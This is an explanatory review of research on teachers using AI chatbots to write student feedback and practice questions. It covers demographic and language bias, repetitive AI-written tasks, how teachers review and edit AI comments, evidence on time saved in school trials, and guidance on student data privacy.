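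The way a student's identity is signalled to the model also affects the result. When Tan and colleagues gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of signalling identity across seven models and found that the choice of signal could change the conclusions about bias (*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*). The findings on stated race are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a teacher just leaves a student's name on an essay.

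Studies of scores also have mixed results. In *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, which used writing by 652 adolescents, adding demographic information to the prompt raised the scores of several groups. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* tested mathematics grading when students' work contained hints about family income, and the bias varied widely by model.

Earlier conversations can also affect a model's scores, even when no one describes the student. Rooein, Benedetto and Hovy (2026), in *EDUBIAS*, had six LLMs score 40 essays under three conditions: with no background, with the stated characteristics of a simulated user, and with that user's past conversations. They built the 200 simulated users from real survey responses. According to the *Teaching* pages of Stanford SCALE's research repository, stated characteristics shifted scores only slightly, but conversation history raised the scores from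 one model, Llama-70B, by 1.57 points.

That increase is relative to scores given without any history, not a gap between two groups of students. A friendly chat about any topic might raise a model's scores. Still, a chatbot may assess an essay differently on an account with a long history than on a new one. A teacher can reduce this risk by turning off the chatbot's memory, if it has one, before asking for comments.

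### Cues in the work itself

Even without names and labels, the wording of an essay might influence the model. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, changed gendered words within students' essays, so that "he wants to be a cowboy" would become "she wants to be a cowgirl". They used 300 essays with male words and 300 with female words, and asked six models for feedback on both versions of each. A separate program measured how much the two sets of feedback differed in meaning.

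Changing male words to female ones in an essay shifted the feedback from all six models, with effect sizes of about 0.26 to 0.35, while changing female words to male ones had almost no effect. Feedback that repeats an essay's own words, such as "cowgirls", doesn't easily explain this difference, because that should happen in both directions. The measure doesn't show which version of the feedback was better.

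In a second experiment, the researchers did not change the essays but described the student as either John at an all-boys school or Emily at an all-girls school. Three models responded differently to the two descriptions, with effect sizes of about 0.2 for GPT-5 mini, 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and over 1.1 for the small Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 showed no detectable difference. Across the experiments, examples of feedback with male cues more often offered choices ("you could explore"), while those with female cues more often gave orders ("you must").

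Du and colleagues also sent 300 unchanged essays a second time to measure how much feedback varies by chance. A teacher who compares her own chatbot's feedback for John and Emily needs the same check. If the chatbot comments on John's evidence and Emily's commas, that could be bias, but the same difference might appear if she sent John's essay twice.

The quality of a student's language is harder to separate from her ideas. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, used 116 Hamburg ninth-graders' answers to a physics question. Students had to explain why two astronauts who have lost radio contact can't hear each other shout, but one faintly hears the other when they press their helmets together. A student who writes "no air so no sound, but helmets touch and it goes through" has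 the main idea but expresses it in weak scientific prose.

An expert had scored each answer from 0 to 2 for understanding and, separately, from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling and punctuation. The researchers compared the expert's understanding scores with those from 11 automatic approaches. Nine were older machine-learning systems, and two were LLMs, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which scored every answer ten times. Both LLMs matched the expert about three quarters of the time. When they didn't, they more often scored too low than too high, especially GPT-4.1, which underrated 23% of answers and overrated 4.5%.

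Among students with the same understanding, each one-point drop in language quality multiplied the odds that an answer was underrated by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the approach. For example, if an approach underrated 10% of answers, not counting those it overrated, a one-point drop in language quality would raise that share to between about 13% and 30%.

The link was in the same direction in all 11 approaches but was statistically significant in only five. All 11 scored the same answers to the same question, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 separate studies would be. Other evidence is mixed. Feser and Tschisgale cite one study in which LLMs gave language more weight than human markers did, and another in which LLMs scored the content of texts by native and non-native speakers equally accurately.

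Telling the model to ignore the language may not be enough. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers mathematics, programming and essays, found that writing style still affected grades despite explicit instructions to disregard it. A teacher could instead ask the model to list the ideas in an answer before it comments, then check the list against what the student wrote. Neither study tested this, but she would at least see whether the model had missed an idea.

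### Tailoring and stereotyping

Teachers add details about a student because they want better comments, and good teachers adapt their feedback. A student who reads English slowly may need shorter sentences, and one who has nearly given up may need to hear what she did well before she will read the rest. Tan and colleagues accept that some personalisation may be desirable, so a difference between two students' comments isn't proof of bias.

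A label gives the LLM much less information than the teacher has. A teacher who types that a student is learning English may be thinking of a girl who argues well but mixes up her tenses. The LLM gets only the category, so its comments draw on whatever its training text associates with English learners. A prompt that asks for comments suited to the student's needs also implies that the label is relevant to those needs. This may be why even "The student is White" slightly increased the use of words typical of comments for Black and Hispanic students.

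Tailored feedback responds to something the student has done or needs, while stereotyped feedback uses a guess about the student's group to fill in what the teacher left out. One test is whether the comment would suit any other student with the same draft and the same need. Simple wording for a slow reader passes this test. One model's comment failed it by advising a supposedly Hispanic student to mention family responsibilities, when the student's essay said only that students might have "other important things to do".

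Feedback tailored to a student should also keep the main criticism. If an English learner uses the Neptune quotation to show that Macbeth feels no guilt, the teacher might reasonably ask her, "What does Macbeth want the sea to do? Can it?" These questions are easier to read than a comment about contradictory evidence, but they address the same problem. If the teacher only corrected her verbs, her argument would stay the same.

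For this reason, typing the student's need is safer than typing the label. "She mixes past and present tense; make one comment on that and one on her argument" gives the model something to look for in the draft. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tested whether comments written this way help students more.

### Teachers' own bias

LLMs probably learned much of this from people. "They are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit," Tan told The Hechinger Report. Her paper cites research in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students more praise and less criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. Feser and Tschisgale cite studies in which students' language affected physics teachers' judgements of their understanding, much as it affected the automatic scores.

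None of these studies compares the bias of teachers and LLMs on the same work. The clearest direct comparison is on essay length, where people's scores correlated much more strongly with word count (0.73) than the typical open model's did (0.42). A biased model can affect far more students than a biased teacher, because thousands of classes may use it. A model is also easier to test for bias, because a teacher who marks the same essay twice would remember who wrote it.

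Feser and Tschisgale suggest rechecking answers when the teacher's assessment differs from the model's. This works only if the teacher assesses the answer before seeing the model's assessment, and it will miss good ideas that both assessments underrate because the sentences are clumsy.

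## Which kinds of questions and comments AI tends to produce

Ten questions can all be correct and at the right level but require only one kind of thinking. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" requires a student to carry out a procedure. "Jana says 4(x + 3) = 4x + 3; explain her mistake" requires the student to follow someone else's reasoning and find the error. A student who can do the first may be stuck on the second, and a worksheet of ten equations wouldn't show this. A teacher who checks the questions one at a time won't notice that the second kind is missing, because nothing is wrong with any single question. Similarly, thirty comments on essays about Macbeth can each correct a real spelling mistake without making a student think again about Macbeth's guilt.

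### Comparing AI with human writers

The fullest study of this is *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, by Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026). They collected 1,477 mathematics problems from Illustrative Mathematics, a US curriculum, covering 20 units from Grade 6 (age 11) to the later years of high school. They also used 3,021 comments that 61 experienced English teachers had written on 448 school essays. They then gave six models the same two tasks. In mathematics, the models received a description of the unit and had to write one practice problem. In English, they received the assignment and the essay and had to comment on particular passages.

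The researchers first removed faulty problems and comments so that errors would not count as variety. Three small LLMs judged each one, and the researchers or a stronger LLM settled disagreements. The table shows the pass rates for some of the checks.

| Writer | Problems solvable | Problems fit the unit | Comments accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.3% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
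| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.9% | 98.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 98.2% | 99.3% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 91.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.1% | 98.0% | 82.3% |

The human writers were better than they look here. Their problems that did not fit the unit were review questions, which the curriculum included on purpose. The judges also rejected some human comments because they were terse ("comma after to"), and others even though they correctly pointed out a contradiction with an earlier part of the essay. The perfect scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini also need some caution, since a comment on a misspelt word is easy to get right.

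### How alike the questions and comments are

Tan and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. Self-BLEU compares pairs of texts written for the same unit or assignment and scores them from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of words they share. Embedding similarity uses another model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measures how close the lists are. A score of 1 means the lists match.

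All six models wrote more repetitive mathematics problems and comments than the human writers did, as measured by both Self-BLEU and embedding similarity. For the problems, GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 on Self-BLEU and 0.65 on embedding similarity, compared with 0.39 and 0.35 for the human writers. The gaps were smaller for comments, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.46 on Self-BLEU and the teachers scored 0.27.

Neither measure shows what a student has to do. "A taxi charges $5 plus $3 a mile. How far can you go for $20?" shares hardly any words with "Solve 3x + 5 = 20", but it leads to the same equation. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 sort the mathematics problems into nine types of task. It also labelled the comments by the kind of revision requested and the wording of the request.

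| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that ask for a calculation | 49% | 81% |
| Comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Comments that ask for more detail or content | 18% | 28% |
| Comments that correct the text directly | 25% | 56% |
| Comments that give an instruction | 47% | 73% |

The last four rows overlap because one comment could have several labels. In each row, something already common among human writers was even more common with AI. Calculations and routine constructions, such as drawing a graph or writing an equation, made up 96% of the AI problems. Problems about someone's reasoning, like Jana's, and problems that involved matching different representations of the same thing each made up less than 1%. AI comments also contained fewer questions, and they seldom prompted students to connect ideas across an essay or judge whether their own writing worked.

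In one unit on negative numbers, a human-written problem described a submarine at −340 metres that could rise only in 60-metre stages, and asked how many stages it would need to reach the surface. GPT-5.2's problems for the same unit included "Compute: (−7) + 12" and "Compute: (−9)(−5)". Tan and colleagues chose their printed examples from the units with the widest gaps between human and AI problems, so the difference is usually smaller.

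### Asking for variety

Tan and colleagues tried to get more varied responses with two prompts that each requested 20 responses at once. One asked the model to estimate how likely each response was, a technique meant to bring out less typical ones. The other asked for responses that "represent diverse instructional values".

For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, these prompts reduced Self-BLEU by about a third and embedding similarity by 28%. Gemini's mathematics problems became as varied in meaning as the human ones. But across the models, the share of calculation problems fell only from 81% to 64%, and problems about reasoning or matching representations stayed almost as rare. Part of the new variety was just different names and numbers. Masking these removed between a quarter and a half of the two models' improvement in Self-BLEU for mathematics.

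Calculations and routine constructions still made up 96% of the mathematics problems that two small models wrote after further training on the human-written material. One form of this training produced more comments containing questions, but many were stock phrases, such as "Why is this relevant?", that could apply to almost any paragraph.

Switching to another chatbot may not add much variety. Nguyen and Singla (2025) warn in *Divergent-Convergent Thinking in Large Language Models for Creative Problem Generation* that different models produce similar problems, and other researchers found that they also produce similar distractors.

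### How far the comparison holds

The human-written problems all came from one curriculum, which Tan and colleagues describe as high quality. Other material may be much less varied. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Tools Transform Low-Demand Math Tasks?*, cite research showing that many curricula contain too many tasks that require only memory or a set procedure. A teacher whose textbook problems are four-fifths calculation would lose no variety by using AI. The English teachers were also a select group, recruited through training programmes in writing instruction.

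The mathematics prompt probably also made the AI problems more uniform. It asked for one problem at a time, so the model could not avoid repeating itself, and it ruled out problems with several parts, which were common in the human set. Asking for ten questions in one message is more like the requests for 20, so for a teacher who does this, 64% may be a better estimate than 81% of the share of questions that would be calculations.

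Labelling errors are a smaller concern. The researchers checked 100 mathematics problems by hand and agreed with Claude's labels for 88% of them, and agreement was higher for comments. Errors at that rate could hardly explain a gap of 32 percentage points, but they do make the shares below 1% less certain.

A larger gap in the evidence is that no students took part. Tan and colleagues argue that uniform material narrows the thinking students get to do, but they did not test whether students learned less from it or found it boring. Children learning to add fractions need a lot of practice, so their teacher may want ten calculations for one lesson. The case for more variety is stronger if she uses AI all term and asks only for calculations.

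### Naming the kind of question

None of the prompts in that study named a type of task, though teachers can easily do so. Fox and colleagues tested a similar approach with 11 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and MagicSchool. They gave each tool six simple mathematics tasks and a published guide that sorts tasks by the thinking they require. They then asked the tool to rewrite each task at a named higher level, where students use a procedure in a way that helps them understand why it works.

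The tools met the target 64% of the time on average. Of the failures, 14 were still too routine and nine were too ambitious. MagicSchool's version of a question about decimals and percentages required students to use long division and then explain the process. The experts who judged it called the explanations "window dressing", because students could follow the steps without understanding them. At the other extreme, a tool called Coteach turned a single true-or-false question, whether 4/100 is less than 4/96, into a seven-question project on school gardens. Students had to draw diagrams, use two methods, find a general rule and write a problem of their own.

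Each tool was given only six tasks, so one more success raises its score by 17 percentage points, and the ranking of tools means little. The experts were also supposed to fail any rewrite that changed the original numbers, which a teacher might accept, although they passed at least one that had changed them.

In *From Memorization to Creation*, naming a level of Bloom's taxonomy in the prompt helped less. Six mostly small models wrote computer science questions, and 36% to 58% of each model's usable questions matched the named level. Five of the six did better this way than when they had to infer the level from an example. Most of the mismatched questions were at least two levels too high. These figures are rough because other LLMs assigned the levels, and their labels matched experts' only 47% of the time on a set of social science questions.

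Both studies named a level of thinking, which is open to interpretation. Describing the task itself leaves less to interpret. For the fractions class, a teacher could ask for six calculations and one question of each of these kinds:

- Explain a mistake: "Maya says 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. What did she do wrong?"
- Judge without calculating: "Is 1/2 + 2/5 more or less than 1? How do you know?"
- Create an example: "Write two fractions with different denominators that add up to 3/4."

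Neither study tested a prompt like this, but the teacher can see at a glance whether the LLM followed it.

### Comments that do the student's work

A comment can also leave the student too little to do by supplying the correction. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct corrections, such as "Change 'eat' to 'ate'", from hints, such as "Change 'eat' to the past tense". GPT-4o and two people with English teaching experience commented on the same 197 errors by learners of English. The people gave hints for 41% of the errors, while GPT-4o gave them for at most 3%, even though its prompt encouraged hints and included examples.

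Experienced teachers rated GPT-4o's comments as highly as the human ones, at about 4.5 out of 5, without knowing who had written them, so a teacher skimming AI comments may see nothing wrong with them. The 41% is not a neutral standard, because both people co-wrote the study, which set out to encourage hints. But Tan and colleagues, who used newer models and teachers with no such stake, also found that AI gave more than twice as many direct corrections as teachers did.

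Tan and colleagues found that when models commenting on essays suggested text for a student to add or substitute, they suggested more of it than teachers did. If the comment on a *Macbeth* paragraph includes a finished sentence about Neptune's ocean, the student can paste it in without working out what it means. *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue* (Mah, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled teachers' comments were more like a conversation than the models' were, and treated students as writers with decisions to make.

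The complaint that AI comments are too long has less consistent support. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) found that teachers who edited AI comments typically cut explanation. But in *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of university students' answers, comments from three models averaged 23 to 28 words, while the instructors' averaged 59. Length probably depends mostly on the prompt, where a teacher can set a limit.

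However, short comments are not necessarily better focused. On the weakest answers in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, 31.5% of the instructors' comments pointed out a misconception, compared with 5% to 7% of the models'. About half of the models' comments on those answers contained praise, more than twice the instructors' share. In the tutoring study described earlier, models chose "conceptual gap" too often when they had to pick a cause from a list. The two results are compatible, because a model that can name a misconception when asked may still leave it out of an ordinary comment.

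How often AI gives praise also depends on the request. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) asked six models, most of them from 2024, for a single comment on each paragraph of university students' writing. In the composition course, the models hardly ever gave praise. Praise made up 27% of the instructor's comments on first drafts and 85% on final drafts, when there was little left to revise. The models' comments changed less from draft to draft than the instructor's, even though the prompt identified the draft and included earlier feedback.

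Across all the courses, for three of the six models, more than half of the comments were requests for more detail. Listing and defining the types of comment in the prompt generally did not bring the mix closer to the teachers'. However, those prompts didn't specify how many comments of each type to write, which a teacher can do.

### When to correct directly

A direct correction is often the right choice, partly because some errors don't break a general rule. A learner who writes "We put down the fire" can't work out "put out" from grammar, so a hint would only leave him guessing. Coyne and colleagues cite research in which teachers directly corrected 65% of these errors, but only 37% of errors that did break a rule. Similarly, a teacher might change "Macbeth regrets to kill Duncan" to "regrets killing", but respond to "Macbeth kill Duncan" with "Check the ending of your verb."

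Research on second-language writing gives no general reason to prefer hints. *The Relationship between Metalinguistic Knowledge, Error Type, and Explicitness* (Brown) reports that recent reviews that pool many studies suggest supplying the correction has advantages over only marking where the error is. One such review, summarised in ELT Research Bites' *Written Feedback*, suggests that direct correction may suit less proficient learners better. A hint helps only a student who knows enough to act on it. These reviews concern grammar, so they offer little evidence on whether feedback should supply a student's argument.

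Correcting minor errors directly can also help a student concentrate on the main task. If the next draft is meant to improve an argument about guilt, the teacher does little harm by correcting "seperate" herself.

The case for withholding the answer is strongest when finding it is the point of the exercise. *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026) describes a university quiz system in which the LLM must not reveal the solution. If a question about the bracket doesn't help the student who turned 3(x + 4) into 3x + 4, the teacher can show her a different equation worked in full, such as 5(x + 2) = 30, which becomes 5x + 10 = 30 and gives x = 4. This shows her the method but still leaves her to solve her own equation.

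A teacher can prompt the LLM to correct spelling and word choice directly, ask questions about the argument, and never write sentences for the student. Generally encouraging GPT-4o to give hints had almost no effect, so newer models may also need firmer instructions. Coyne and colleagues got hints for 40% of errors by making the model fill in ready-made comment patterns, some of which were hints. The teachers rated these comments slightly lower, mainly because the model used a pattern even when none fitted. A teacher who supplies patterns such as "What does ___ suggest about ___?" should also tell the LLM to leave out the comment if none fits the draft.

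## What teachers check and change, and whether they save time

Even a carefully worded prompt will sometimes produce a faulty question or comment. Teacher review before students see the material, the safeguard usually cited, limits the harm only if the teacher reads the material, can recognise a fault, has time to deal with it and improves the text when she edits it.

Suppose an LLM writes "Strong evidence here" beside the paragraph that uses the Neptune quotation to show that Macbeth feels no guilt. A teacher who skims the comment will see nothing wrong, because it is short, polite and plausible. To catch the mistake, she has to read the student's paragraph and notice that the quotation contradicts the claim. Then she has to write a better comment, and she may have thirty to check in one evening.

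### How many comments teachers change

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) analysed 1,349 comments that an LLM drafted for 117 teachers on Tutoria, a platform for marking short written answers. The teacher first tags an answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The LLM (GPT-4 at first, later DeepSeek-V3) receives the question, answer and tag, and drafts a comment of about 43 words. The teacher can then send the comment as it is, edit it or rewrite it.

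Teachers sent 1,050 of the comments (77.8%) unchanged. About half the teachers (57) never edited one, while the most active tenth edited around two thirds or more. However, the average teacher handled only 11.5 comments, and the numbers were so uneven that many must have handled just a few. Teachers who never edited a comment were therefore not necessarily careless, since the few they received may all have been good.

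Teachers in the study by Walkington and colleagues also accepted 78% of their personalised practice problems unchanged. The match is probably a coincidence, since the tasks were so different, but both results suggest that most of what an LLM drafts reaches students unedited.

### What an unchanged comment can mean

Tutoria's log doesn't show whether a teacher read an unchanged comment closely and agreed with it, or sent it without reading it. The researchers warn against treating acceptance as agreement, because teachers may accept a comment when they are short of time or want to avoid the effort of editing it.

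Few changes were also to be expected because the answers were short and covered chemistry and computing topics, such as the periodic table and computer architecture, which leave less room for disagreement than an essay does. The teachers had also judged each answer before the LLM wrote anything, which should prevent most praise for wrong answers. A teacher who pastes thirty essays into a chatbot may not have judged them first.

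An invented example shows how little the 77.8% reveals on its own. Suppose an LLM drafts 300 comments and 5% of them, or 15, contain a mistake. The teachers edit 67 comments, about the same share as on Tutoria, and whenever they edit a wrong comment, they correct it. If they correct a share c of the wrong comments, then

wrong comments that reach students = 300 × 0.05 × (1 − c).

If teachers pick comments to edit at random, c is about 0.22, and about 12 wrong comments reach students. Fewer wrong comments reach students as teachers get better at choosing which ones to edit.

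| Share of wrong comments corrected | Wrong comments that reach students | Sound comments edited | All comments sent unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (random) | about 12 | about 64 | 233 |
| 60% | 6 | 58 | 233 |
| 80% | 3 | 55 | 233 |
| 100% | 0 | 52 | 233 |

Teachers send 233 comments unchanged in every row, so a figure of 78% could result from either perfect checking or checking that is no better than chance. To tell these apart, researchers would have to judge the accuracy of each draft independently and then see which ones the teachers changed. The Tutoria study did not do this.

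The example is also optimistic because it counts every edit to a wrong comment as a correction. A teacher can easily shorten a comment without removing the false sentence.

Software might help teachers by flagging the comments that most need attention. The Tutoria researchers trained several programs to predict, from the text alone, which comments teachers would edit. Given one edited and one unedited comment, the best program picked the edited one about 75% of the time, although the plausible range went down to 54%. Such a program learns what teachers tend to change, which may differ from what is wrong. If teachers usually overlook short, confidently worded mistakes, the program will fail to flag them too.

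### Whether teachers can spot the faults

Reviewers miss some faults even when they are looking for them. The educators who reviewed Vietnamese exam questions rated one as mathematically correct even though two of its answer options were right. Experienced teachers gave high ratings to GPT-4o's comments on English learners' errors, although those comments nearly always supplied the correction. Both groups were reviewing material for a study, and a teacher checking worksheets between lessons is unlikely to do better.

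Some teachers also find the checking hard. In a National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) trial of ChatGPT for lesson preparation, described below, only about half of the teachers found it easy to review what the chatbot produced.

Training seems to help. In *Not Faster, but Better*, Glave, Lopez and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 1,269 sixth-grade teachers in 390 public schools in Lima, Peru, during the 2025 school year. Teachers in 196 of the schools could attend a one-day training session and received a licence for Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, then light support through weekly WhatsApp messages for eight months. The other 194 schools were the comparison group. Lopez, Molina and Zarate (2025) say in the trial's public registration, *AI in the Classroom*, that the training included practice in designing formative assessments and adapting lesson plans for students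 at different levels.

At the end of the year, teachers in both groups wrote prompts, which graders scored blind. Teachers in the programme wrote markedly better prompts, even when judged by a scoring guide that the researchers had designed independently of the training. They were also better at catching weak AI outputs. Older teachers, who had started furthest behind, gained the most.

This is encouraging, since the programme was cheap and the trial was large. But the researchers tested teachers' judgement with survey scenarios, and being asked about a scenario alerts teachers that something may be wrong. A teacher checking comments for her own class gets no such warning, so she may catch fewer faults.

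### What editing does to a comment

When teachers on Tutoria edited a comment, they mostly made it shorter and simpler. Edited comments went from 48 words to 41 on average and kept most of their meaning. "Corrective" comments say whether the answer is right, or give the right answer, with little explanation. "High-information" comments add an explanation, a strategy or a prompt for the student to think further, and their share fell from 60% of the drafts that teachers chose to edit to 48% of the versions they sent.

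Shorter comments can be better, but shortening one may remove the explanation a student needs. The study cites research in which trainee English teachers worried that AI feedback was too long and dense for students. Suppose a student puts sodium in group 2 of the periodic table because it has two full shells of electrons. The LLM drafts, "Sodium does have two full shells, but the group depends on the outer shell. How many electrons are there?" If the teacher cuts this to "No, sodium is in group 1", the comment is quicker to read. But the student can copy the answer and make the same mistake with chlorine, which also has two full shells but is not in group 2.

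Some edits added information that the LLM probably did not have. One teacher kept the verdict that an answer was correct but replaced the rest of the comment with a warning about possible plagiarism. Another replaced an English comment with one in Brazilian Portuguese. A third changed "Congratulations! You were correct in stating…" to "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." The LLM had been given the teacher's own tag for that answer, so either its comment did not fit the tag or the teacher had changed their mind.

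Teachers can also make a sound comment worse. The researchers point out that some teachers believe things about learning that the evidence does not support, such as the idea that each student has a "learning style". A teacher who considers a student a visual learner might replace a good question about the outer shell with advice to draw a colourful poster.

The study did not compare how students responded to edited and unedited comments, so it can't show whether the edits helped. Results may also differ with other software. FeedbackWriter, which Lu and colleagues built for economics essays, lets teaching assistants accept, edit or reject each suggestion.

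### Time saved on preparing lessons

Two randomised trials in England found that AI saved teachers time on preparation. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research on teaching, paid for both, and NFER evaluated them.

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week study of 259 science teachers in 68 schools. One group used ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13). The other group agreed to prepare theirs without generative AI. In the last five weeks, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on this preparation and the other group spent 81.5, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

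Teachers usually used ChatGPT for only one or two parts of a lesson, most often to write questions or quizzes or to find ideas for activities. This makes the trial more relevant to practice questions than its title suggests, although it did not time question-writing separately. A panel of experts compared a sample of resources from the two groups without knowing how teachers had made them, and found no evidence of a difference in quality. The panel judged only the resources, and in the trial that Barshay reported, AI in teaching undermined learning. That is a reason to check students' results too before counting saved time as a gain.

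The second trial tested Aila, a free lesson-planning tool from Oak National Academy, which provides curriculum materials to schools in England. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, published in October 2026, reports on 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11 in 108 schools. Teachers who could use Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, about 49 minutes less than the comparison group, which spent about three hours and 19 minutes. Unlike in the ChatGPT trial, both groups could use other AI tools.

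The size of that saving is hard to reconcile with how little teachers used the tool. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. For a primary teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, and each would have to save her nearly half an hour. But the comparison group spent only about eight minutes per lesson on average.

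One explanation is that teachers kept Aila for lessons they had to plan from scratch, which take much longer than average. That fits the tool's purpose and its greater benefit for newer teachers. But teachers recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so some may have reported the saving they expected. The EEF gave both trials a high security rating, meaning it has high confidence in the results. AI probably saves some preparation time, but how many minutes it saves is less certain.

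### Why teachers in Peru saved no time

The programme in Peru sharply increased teachers' use of AI but saved them no time on any of the seven core tasks that Glave and colleagues asked about. The researchers describe the results as precisely estimated, which means that the trial was large enough to rule out all but small savings. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, provided part of the funding through its AI Economy Institute, so the sponsor's interests are unlikely to explain a finding of no saving.

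The Peruvian and English results can both be right, because the trials made different comparisons. Roy and colleagues compared teachers who used ChatGPT for a particular task with teachers who agreed not to use AI at all. The Peruvian trial compared schools that had the programme with schools that did not, regardless of how much their teachers used AI. According to the World Bank, which ran the programme, teachers had access to AI tools before it began. Some teachers in the comparison group may have been using these tools, and some in the programme may have seldom used Copilot. Either would shrink the difference between the groups.

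This can't be the whole explanation, since teachers in the Aila trial's comparison group could also use AI and the trial still found a saving. How the trials measured time may also matter. Teachers in the Aila trial filled in a diary each week, whereas those in Peru answered a survey at the end of the school year. Teachers can more easily record how long planning took that week than estimate how long it usually takes, and errors in those estimates could hide small savings.

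Teachers may also use the time they save to do more. In the ChatGPT trial, they typically spent it on other planning or teaching tasks or used it to reduce their overall workload. A Peruvian teacher who used to write one worksheet in 40 minutes might now write three versions for different groups in the same time. She would report no time saved, although her students might be better off. Better prompts and more careful checking are consistent with this explanation, but the published results do not show whether it is correct. The researchers also planned to compare students' mathematics and reading scores, and the World Bank still describes the effect on learning as an open question.

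*AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) suggests something similar about teachers' whole workload. Half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours, and one in ten said it had increased their workload. *Teachers' use of AI soars* (Tes, 2026), apparently about the same survey, adds that teachers' enthusiasm for AI is fading rapidly. The 25 minutes saved in the ChatGPT trial is less than 1% of a 50-hour week.

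### Time spent on feedback

The two English trials measured time spent on lesson preparation, and the time saved there may not carry over to comments on students' work. A teacher can check a fraction question in seconds, but to check a comment on an essay she has to read the essay, which is much of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

Suppose a teacher comments on thirty *Macbeth* drafts (the figures here are invented). She takes three minutes to read each draft and two to write the comment, for a total of 150 minutes. With AI, she spends 10 minutes setting up the prompt and pasting in the drafts. She still reads every draft (90 minutes), reads the AI comments (15 minutes) and rewrites seven of them (14 minutes). That takes 129 minutes, so she saves 21.

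If she reads only the comments and not the students' drafts, the job takes 25 minutes and saves her over two hours, but she can't tell whether "Strong evidence here" is true. A large time saving on feedback can therefore be a sign that nobody has compared the comments with the work. Checking some of the drafts would save less time than this, but more than checking them all.

Actual figures will vary with the length of the work and the teacher's speed. Tools that highlight the passage each comment is based on might cut the reading time, but a teacher who reads only those passages could miss a problem elsewhere in the essay. She would also learn less about her class, because reading thirty drafts shows her which scene to teach again.

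Schools are adopting such tools anyway. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, which Singapore's education ministry conceived in 2025 to help teachers give detailed feedback on essays. It started with geography and is due to extend to English, history and social studies. A fair test of a tool like this would time the checking as well as the drafting and count the mistakes that reach students. The Education Endowment Foundation's next trial, described in *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, is about planning again. College teachers in England will keep weekly diaries for it from February to May 2027.

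### What official guidance asks of teachers

Official guidance generally makes the teacher responsible for checking. Wespieser's article on AI use in English schools ends with a reminder to follow the Department for Education's policy on generative AI, its product safety standards and its guidance on keeping children safe. Under the 2025 version of that policy, the person who produces a document and their organisation are responsible for its quality and content, whatever tool was used. NFER's *ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation*, a poster for teachers rather than government policy, also advises them always to verify the output.

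The policy recommends keeping personal data out of generative AI tools. If a school strictly needs to use such data, it must ensure the product complies with data protection law, and it should be open with the people whose data it processes. A school also must not let a company train AI models on students' original work unless the school has permission or an exception to copyright applies. Before uploading students' essays, a teacher therefore needs to know whether her school has approved the tool and whether its provider trains on what she uploads.

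In the United States, the main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, generally requires a school to get a parent's written consent before disclosing information from those records that identifies a student. The law makes an exception for contractors that do a job the school's own staff would otherwise do, provided the school keeps direct control over how they use the records. A company with a suitable contract may qualify, but a teacher's personal account with a free chatbot probably doesn't. In a July 2025 letter on paying for AI with federal funds, the US Department of Education said that responsible use should, among other things, be led by educators, be transparent and protect students' data.

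A teacher who is open about data must still decide whether to label each comment that AI drafted. The Tutoria study cites research in which students rated the same feedback as less credible and lower in quality when they knew it came from AI, so a label may lead them to ignore good advice. But students may trust a teacher less if they later discover that AI wrote comments they thought were hers. She could explain at the start of term how she uses AI and what she checks, and ask students to tell her if a comment doesn't match their work. Their reports would also catch some mistakes she missed, but few students will report undeserved praise.

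Removing a student's name before uploading an essay is sensible and usually enough to anonymise a paragraph on Macbeth's guilt, but a personal essay may still identify its author by mentioning a parent's illness, a football club and a street name. For personal work, the teacher can describe the problem without pasting in the text, or write the comment herself.

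## Whether students learn more from AI-written practice and teaching material

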